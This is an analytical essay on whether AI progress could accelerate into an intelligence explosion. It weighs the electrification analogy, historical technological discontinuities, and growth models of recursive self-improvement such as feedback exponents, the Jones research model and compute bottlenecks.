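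The delay came from factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. At first, owners kept most of this system and used electric motors to turn shorter shafts, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter building that no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. They could also change one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the resulting increase in output mattered more than the energy saved.

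A factory owner had to build a new plant to get these gains, and the old one usually still worked. *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914, when large regional utilities replaced small local generators, and in the 1920s firms were investing heavily in new plants anyway.

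Britain provides a partial check on this explanation. It set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Productivity in British manufacturing grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. British factories also caught up with American ones in using electric power by the end of the 1930s, since they could copy a method Americans had worked out. But their productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think American firms gained more partly because wages had jumped after mass immigration ended, which pushed firms to reorganise, and partly because more American workers had been to high school. So electrification was only one cause of the American surge.

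David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why productivity growth was disappointing even as computers spread quickly. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power that came from motors driving individual tools and machines grew by about 26% a year, and so did computers' share of the work done by business equipment between 1979 and 1997. David and Wright warn that such a match is probably a coincidence. They thought the electrical precedent showed that it was too early to give up on computers, but not whether or when productivity would surge. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about ten years later.

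### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is the best-known application of this history to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform society. They offer this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

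Their argument divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations change the way they work. Narayanan gives an example from programming in his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and the last stage might be software tailored to each person. By O'Reilly's account, the argument is that this last stage takes the longest because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change.

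Narayanan and Kapoor allow that recursive self-improvement might speed up the invention of AI methods without any clear bound, but they think AI is more likely to automate research gradually than to take it over at a single moment. Even if new methods came very quickly, they would still have to pass through the slower stages that follow invention. Narayanan and Kapoor also think some abilities can improve only through use. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put cars on real roads to discover rare and dangerous situations, and safety limited how fast they could do so.

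*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound, because AI could spread through offices no faster than electricity spread through factories and still do something no motor ever did, such as design its successor.

The history of electricity is good evidence about how organisations adapt to a new technology, but poor evidence about how fast AI systems improve. An intelligence explosion requires a few AI companies to use AI well in their own research, rather than thousands of firms to reorganise. These companies are young, have few old procedures to protect and employ the people who build the tools. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that this kind of adoption is already well advanced.

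Such companies might even find the history encouraging. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little compared with those who rebuilt the factory around the motor. If AI companies are still running research projects designed for human teams, with AI doing the parts that fit, their biggest speed-up may come after they redesign the work. That is speculation, but it follows from David's explanation as naturally as the prediction of delay does.

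Slow adoption could still hold back AI's capabilities, because customers' payments help fund the computing power for the next models. If most firms took twenty years to get much out of AI, investors might stop paying for ever-larger data centres long before then.

### Adoption by early 2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Electric motors did not spread at a comparable speed. Firms have been slower to adopt AI, and at the start of 2026 about 18% of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used it. Electric motors took about twenty years from their introduction to supply 12% of the power used in American factories.

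But these figures measure different things. A firm counts as a user in the Census survey if it uses AI for any part of its business, whereas the factory figures measure how much of the work electricity did. Under the Census method, a factory with one electric fan would have counted as a user of electricity. The Census figure also depends on the survey's wording. Until late 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the share was around 10%. That share nearly doubled when the bureau began to ask about all business functions.

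In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer people who cite such numbers by distinguishing instant access to a tool from meaningful use of it. Some evidence from OpenAI supports them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that before the company changed how ChatGPT chose between models, fewer than 1% of free users and about 7% of subscribers to its paid Plus plan used its reasoning models on a given day. The reasoning models had been OpenAI's best for hard problems for most of a year.

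The data therefore count against the expectation that AI would reach people as slowly as electricity did, but they don't show whether organisations will adapt faster. Hours of use and changes in productivity would be better evidence of that, and in July 2026 the Stanford lab's productivity indicators still showed no break. Narayanan and Kapoor should also say what level of use would count as meaningful, because otherwise they can dismiss any figure as mere access.

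As an account of how technology spreads, David's explanation does well on the Cause test. It identifies the obstacle, and today's firms face a similar one in procedures, contracts and job descriptions built around human workers. On the Intervention test, it implies that a new firm should benefit sooner than an old one, which anyone can check. The comparison across American industries counts as Other evidence, since output per unit of capital rose most where electrification went furthest. On the Forecast test, the explanation has one vague success, the productivity revival of the 1990s.

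The main limit of the comparison with electricity is that a motor can't redesign a factory, whereas AI systems may be able to plan the reorganisation that makes them useful, or take over a job as it stands, as a new employee would. Either would shorten the delay, but we can't tell by how much from the history of electricity. The comparison fails the Cause test when applied to the growth of AI's capabilities, because factory electrification had no counterpart to AI doing AI research.

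### Ten sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden improvements in technology to see how often they happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that the group examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and another five that put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. A further 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the group's best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too unclear for these jumps to mean much.

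AI Impacts (2019) measures the size of a jump by the years of progress it represents. The researchers fit a straight line or an exponential to the earlier records, calculate how long that trend would have taken to reach the new record, and subtract the years that actually passed. They call a jump *robust* if they judge that it clearly departs from an established trend.

The record height for a structure rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. The extra 49.5 metres would have taken about 43,000 years if height had continued to grow by the same number of metres per year, or about 11,500 years if it had continued to grow by the same percentage. The jump is enormous on either trend, but the two estimates differ almost fourfold.

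| Event | What jumped | Change | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | Start of a century of ever-taller pyramids |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 (two jumps) | Time to send a short message | Over a week to hours, then far less | Electric signals replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About five times heavier than any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
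| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 1 mile to 25 miles | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and gave up accuracy for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly doubled | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
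| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with the same weight of TNT | About 2 times to about 4,500 times | A new source of energy and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Speed of a weapon between continents | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | A missile has to go very fast to get that far |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | About 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero | A new class of materials |

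The transatlantic flight of 1919 is probably the most useful of these for thinking about AI. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its range was a few hundred feet. Aircraft got faster year after year without affecting the transatlantic speed record until their range reached the width of the ocean, and then all of that improvement showed up in the record at once.

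Something similar could happen with AI research. Suppose AI systems get steadily faster and cheaper at every part of a research project except one, which still needs a person. That person will limit total progress. Once AI can do the last part too, the pace could jump even though no single ability jumped. Grace notes that someone who tracked the speed and range of rockets could have forecast the jump of 1957. Likewise, an AI forecaster would do better to track each ability that a research project needs than to extrapolate from overall progress.

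Christiano expects smooth progress mainly where many people are working on something valuable, which would help explain several of the ten jumps. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon, so earlier builders may have been able to make something similar but seen no reason to. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation less well, since they were extremely valuable. But physicists had discovered fission only a few years before, and a single government spent about $23 billion in today's money on the project. AI companies already spend far more than that and watch their competitors closely. This makes an unexpected leap by one of them less likely, but it doesn't rule out a new idea as significant as fission.

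### How often technologies jump

The table gives four attempts to turn the study into a probability. The last three are based on the work of a forecaster who took 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia and judged each one after some quick reading.

| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends in the AI Impacts study with at least one large, robust jump | 32% |
| Technologies from the Wikipedia list with a "big" jump | 24% |
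| The same, if a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test | 8% |
| Chance of a large, robust jump in a given technology in a given year | about 0.1% |

The highest figure comes from a collection that AI Impacts assembled by looking for jumps. The group gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. AI Impacts (2015) therefore calls the rate a "loose upper bound". The forecaster's list avoids this bias but relies on one person's judgement, and the factor of one third is his guess.

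Whether the record shows a sudden jump depends as much on what is measured as on which technologies are chosen. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a huge advance only for short messages. The neural network AlexNet began the modern AI boom in 2012 by winning an image recognition contest by a wide margin. But AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates, so it was not a large jump by that measure.

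The *Great Eastern* shows that the size of a jump depends on the curve used to measure it. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used British warships as a stand-in and put the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes fit a hyperbola better, one that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Even a far larger ship could not have been much further ahead of this curve, because the curve passes every finite size by the late 1860s.

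An intelligence explosion that followed a hyperbola would not count as a jump either, for the same reason. The study is therefore relevant to the fear that one company will suddenly leap ahead of its own trend and everyone else's, but much less so to the claim that feedback will make the trend itself steeper. The ships' hyperbolic trend did not last. On many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

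A bare rate of 8% or 32% fails the Cause and Intervention tests, because it doesn't explain why technologies jump and so can't be used to judge whether more spending or more competition would make a jump in AI more likely. The individual cases do better on these tests. The explanation of the 1919 flight, for instance, describes a process and implies that longer-range aircraft in 1910 would have made the jump smaller. In both surveys, large jumps are uncommon but far from unknown, which is modest support on the Other evidence test. To run the Forecast test, someone would have to apply the rate to technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would develop. The rate is also limited because it comes entirely from technologies that people improved.

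### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, and only secondarily about the technology itself. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think none of the answers to these questions can be proved scientifically.

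Sceptics of a fast takeoff cite electricity and believers cite nuclear weapons, much like what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that supports its view. The S-curves that sceptics favour are no more reliable. Fisher and Severini give the example of Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who has fitted S-curves to many processes. In 2005 he estimated that internet use would level off at about 72% of people. In the United States it has reached about 92%, though Modis had said that his figure was only notional.

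The dispute over electricity is mainly about cause. Nearly everyone who expects a fast takeoff accepts that factories took forty years to electrify, but they deny that the cause of that delay also limits AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute their disagreement with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid takeoff, to different assumptions about cause and effect. Such assumptions can be checked. If companies that rebuild their research around AI gain no more speed than companies that simply add it to existing teams, David's explanation doesn't apply to them.

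Fisher and Severini's third question is also more open to evidence than they suggest. They describe progress as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress stalls if bottlenecks grow faster and accelerates if innovations do. Bloom and his colleagues measured one such bottleneck in their study of chip research. A similar measurement for AI would be difficult, but people with opposite views of history could agree on it.

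## Chain reactions and the equations of self-improvement

People who expect an intelligence explosion often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, which also feeds on itself and has a sharp threshold. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows until something stops it if the average is more than one.

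Yudkowsky's example is the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Once the team had stacked 57 layers, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If that average had been 0.9994, a single neutron would have set off a chain of about 1,700 neutrons on average before the chain ended.

The speed of the reaction also depends on how long each generation of neutrons lasts. At 1.0006 successors per neutron, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means that a generation lasts about a tenth of a second on average. Most neutrons in such a pile cause the next fission within roughly a thousandth of a second. The average is much longer because some neutrons, fewer than 1%, come from fragments that decay seconds later. Without these late neutrons,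 a reaction with the same multiplier would have doubled in little more than a second.

Fermi's team measured the multiplier by counting neutrons as the pile grew, and used the counts to predict which layer would take the pile past the threshold. The comparison gives an AI forecaster the form of an equation, but the multiplier has to come from measurements of AI research.

The equation for a nuclear chain reaction needs a different form to describe an intelligence explosion. A neutron is no better at splitting nuclei than its parent was, so a chain reaction with a steady multiplier grows exponentially, and each doubling takes as long as the last. In an intelligence explosion, each AI system is better than its predecessor at improving AI, so the doublings get shorter. The threshold that matters for AI is between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down, rather than between growth and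 decay as in fission.

### The feedback exponent

Ord starts from the equation that most recent models of self-improvement use:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The *feedback exponent* *r* determines how much faster a more capable system improves. Growth is exponential when *r* is 1, hyperbolic when *r* is above 1, and slower than exponential when *r* is below 1. Kremer's simple model of population is the case *r* = 2.

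Capability has to rise twice as far to get from 2 to 4 as it did from 1 to 2, but it rises 2^r times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the first, and the same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it. With *r* = 1.2 the ratio is 0.87, and with *r* = 0.8 it is 1.15. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
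|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Total for 5 doublings | 81 months | 60 months | 46 months |
| Total for 10 doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Total for 20 doublings | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| Infinite after | never | never | 7.7 years |

To know which of the outer columns applies, an observer has to tell 13.8 months from 10.4 using noisy measurements of AI capability. Near the threshold, a small error in *r* barely changes the forecast for the next doubling but greatly changes the forecast for twenty doublings. Below the threshold, progress continues with each doubling taking longer than the one before, whereas a chain reaction dies out.

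### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

To find out what *r* depends on, Ord and others turn to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

In Jones's version, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at the same time usually get less than twice as much done, because some pursue the same idea and all have to coordinate, so *λ* is at most 1. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above 0, a fixed group of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as technology advances.

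With a fixed number of researchers, this equation can't produce even exponential growth. The loop appears when AI does the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power available to run AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this in place of *L* gives

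dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty.

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. When software efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers get about 1.52 times as much done. The problems are also harder, which cuts the percentage gain from any given effort to 0.76 of what it was. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15%, and *r* is 1.2. If the two exponents are swapped, the growth rate falls by 13% and *r* is 0.8.

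Some authors define *r* as the ratio λ/β instead, which is 1.5 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. The two definitions give different values but have the same threshold of 1, so readers can compare whether *r* is above or below 1 across papers, but not the values themselves.

Ideas can get harder to find without *λ* falling below *β*. Bloom and his colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip research, or about four doublings of effort. Those produced about nineteen doublings of chip density, which puts *λ*/*β* for chips at about 4.5.

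Ord says this model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, more than of intelligence, because the AI workforce grows but its members don't get any cleverer. He considers it something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^r, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of formula. Economists use a power of *A* because it is convenient, and nobody has derived it from how AI research works. Consider instead

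dA/dt = A log A

If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. *A* eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every date. The formula isn't far-fetched, since it would hold if there were *A* researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. But Ord thinks growth of this exact kind would be a coincidence, because a little duplicated effort could easily prevent it.

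Ord's second argument is stronger and returns to the time a generation takes. AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, the model helps with research, and a better model follows weeks or months later. Ord calls the length of one step the *generation time*, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions.

Suppose that capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. If we treat this as continuous growth, capability reaches infinity in the time one round takes. In discrete steps, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which takes two and a half years if each round lasts six months. That growth would be extraordinary, but capability would remain finite at every later date, because only finitely many fixed-length rounds fit into any finite period.

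An infinite result therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time each round takes has to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough to keep the total finite. This timing matters more than the size of the gains. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gain in each round. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and adding the same fixed amount every round is enough to reach infinity.

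Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its software tools in seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out quickly. If the generation time stops falling while each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential at a faster rate than before. He sketches a takeoff in phases: exponential growth at human speed, a period of rising growth rates as AI takes over the work, exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau.

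A growth rate that rises by ten percentage points a month never produces a singularity. Yet if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, many people would say that one was on the way. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so without strong assumptions about its form, no measurement over a few years can prove or rule out a singularity. Ord still counts a value of *r* above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence.

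The choice of measure can also create a singularity where nothing remarkable happens. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while its success rate only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, could behave the same way.

None of this makes a takeoff safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

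### Estimates of the loop's strength

Economists can estimate λ/β without knowing either exponent. In Jones's model, technology grows at a steady rate only if growth in research effort makes up for the growing difficulty of research. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both growth rates are measurable in principle, although AI companies publish little of the necessary data.

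Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a model of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen once AI could do all AI research, with no help from better chips. They expect that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be much faster from the start. Whether it then kept speeding up would depend on whether improvements in the AI researchers outweighed the growing difficulty of the problems. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the loop with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Their results depend partly on the size of the initial speed-up and the returns to software research. Based on evidence about diminishing returns, Forethought's *Three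 Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates a better than even chance that the software loop would accelerate after full automation.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

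1. *The return to research.* This works out as λ/β. One estimate has the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falling to a third each year. The number of staff and the amount of computing power at AI companies have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. *The response of capability to better algorithms.* They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.7.
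3. *The response of research to more capable AI.* This is how much more research gets done when the index rises by one point. There is almost no direct evidence about it.

The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Capability had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. It is probably weaker still, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate and because labour is only one input to research.

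Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Besides the threefold figure, they list estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, which cover more of the development process. The table shows their calculation repeated with each estimate, for the reported fourfold gain and for a twofold one, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubled productivity | Loop strength if AI quadrupled it |
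|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The bottom right value is above 1, so two optimistic but published figures would reverse the conclusion. The calculation also averages over all 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the latest points add more than the early ones did. However, research effort may lately have grown much more than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months.

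Cunningham and colleagues' estimate differs from that of the Forethought reports mostly because it describes AI research today rather than after full automation. Forethought's model assumes that AI does all the research, so a 1% gain in software efficiency adds 1% to research labour. On the fourfold figure, Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply that the same gain now adds about 0.56%. The two estimates are compatible, because the loop could be too weak today and strong enough after full automation.

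*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the path between these two situations. More capable AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more of the tasks it already has on the same chips. Acceleration sustains itself only if both capability and efficiency rise fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably rising fast enough, while efficiency is right at the borderline. In simulations that draw the uncertain numbers at random, an explosion occurs 49% of the time, which gives little indication either way. Uncertainty about efficiency contributes 45% of the uncertainty in the result, so he recommends collecting better data on it before anything else.

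The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and full automation would require completing many tasks in sequence, some of which take people weeks. This is good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, since a system can need help with most projects this year and with few of them two years later. Naam notes that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

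The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) compared AI progress with what companies spent on research. Progress had accelerated, but each further unit cost more than the last. They fitted a model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But this finding concerns *β*, and a positive *β* can't settle whether an explosion will happen without a figure for *λ*. The rise in cost per unit also depends on how progress is measured, because a point on a capability index has no natural size.

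Even if the software loop is weak, progress could accelerate by other routes. AI could help design better chips and build more of them, and it could earn money to buy more computing power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek show that such loops reinforce one another, so several loops can cause acceleration together even if each is too weak to cause it alone. According to the Forethought report on three types of explosion, a loop running through software, chip design and chip production would very likely accelerate eventually. It would be slower than a software loop because factories and power stations take years to build.

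### Computing power as a bottleneck

The equation with *L* = *C* × *A* leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

How much this matters depends on what economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more thought can make up for a lack of experiments. The table assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

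| Research labour grows | Research output if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 250,000-fold |

Output has no ceiling if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, output can never pass a fixed ceiling, here a doubling, and the software loop stops accelerating once output gets close to it.

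Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded as the relative prices of labour and computing power changed. If computing power gets cheaper and a company spends a much larger share of its budget on it, labour and computing power are good substitutes. In their baseline model σ was above 1. In a second model, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the leading models, σ was below 1. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which can't be determined from the price data. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

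People who doubt the bottleneck can point out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. Better researchers may also choose their experiments more carefully. People who believe in the bottleneck can reply that improvements found in small models often do little for large ones. Hans Gundlach and others, whose research Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms help only if the company also has enough computing power to use them, and capability stagnates soon after the supply of chips stops growing.

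Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR looked for such obstacles during its investigation at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress in the next twelve months. But METR had no confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's supply of computing power was also growing throughout, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen with a fixed supply.

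### What the loop would improve

An accelerating loop might improve AI only at the tasks that drive the loop. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the *narrow* capability that improves algorithms from the *broad* capability that matters to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability appears in the condition for a runaway loop. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise disputes the common inference that general superintelligence arrives soon after companies automate AI research.

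Hanson raises the same doubt in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* and says it was one of the main points on which he and Yudkowsky differed years ago. If intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning, a system that becomes superb at mathematics and coding should soon be superb at other things, but if it consists of many particular skills, developers have to train each one. People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at other hard tasks, which supports the first view for humans, but Hanson suspects that their brains apply the skills humans share faster and more reliably. Narrow progress could still lead to broader progress, for instance if a system built to improve algorithms found one that learns any subject from very little data.

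### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's objections

Before these models were common, the philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's argument most carefully, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The argument rests on a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, the latest machine would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first, if it makes sense to measure intelligence in such multiples.

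In Ord's terms, this is a constant percentage gain in each generation. If a generation takes six months, the thousandfold gain takes 36 years, and growth is exponential throughout. The thesis therefore gives an explosion in the size of the total gain, but the doublings don't speed up unless the generations also get shorter. Chalmers treated speed separately, as a matter of faster machines designing still faster ones.

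The thesis also does not allow for *β*. It requires a designer that is 10% better to produce a 10% improvement, even though earlier designers have already used the easier ideas. Chalmers thought the thesis might even be too cautious. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an ordinary person is fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and most people design nothing of importance.

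Thorstad replies that this observation covers only a small range of human ability, while the argument needs the relation to hold over many generations far beyond that range. The example is also weak because Turing used other people's mathematics and worked when the parts for a computer already existed, so we can't attribute his machine to his intelligence alone.

Besides arguing that ideas become harder to find, Thorstad argues that progress tends to meet bottlenecks, that hardware has physical limits, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In computer chess, a standard example of the last point, exponentially more computing power brought only steady gains in rating. In a blog post, CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, similarly considered it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence improves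 at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth is barely faster than linear.

Ord has a good answer to the chess example, though not to the whole objection. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point rise multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and neither scale is the natural one for intelligence. The claim that intelligence rises more slowly than resources may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than the machines' actual progress. The loop depends on how much more research the better system does, which chess ratings don't measure.

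In the post's formula, the outcome also depends heavily on whether a better system means more researchers. There is no explosion if capability grows at a rate proportional to log *A*, but growth is faster than any exponential if there are *A* researchers who each contribute log *A*. Software can run in many copies, which has no counterpart in a single chess program playing a single game.

Thorstad's other objections are stronger. Bottlenecks are a serious possibility, as the dispute over σ shows. A thousandfold gain also takes about ten doublings, and *r* has to stay high enough throughout, but nobody has measured *r* over such a range. However, his evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't show that *β* is larger than *λ*, and the chip industry's figures suggest that *β* can be much smaller. The objections therefore give only weak grounds for thinking an explosion improbable.

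Sceptics also draw analogies with chain reactions. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites evolution, which has produced no singularity even though mutation rates and mate choice are themselves subject to natural selection. Invasive species spread until they fill the territory, and smartphone sales soared until nearly everyone had one. Every feedback loop eventually reaches a limit, but these examples don't show where the limit for AI is. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima blew itself apart after less than 2% of its uranium had split, which ended the chain reaction too late to prevent the devastation.

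### An equation borrowed from human research

Jones wrote his equation for economies in which people do the research. Modellers who put AI in the place of *L* are also arguing by analogy, because they reason from a known case to an unknown one. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity of research effort, and explicitly assume that it affects progress in the same way whatever it consists of. This lets them use past data on human effort to predict the effect of AI effort.

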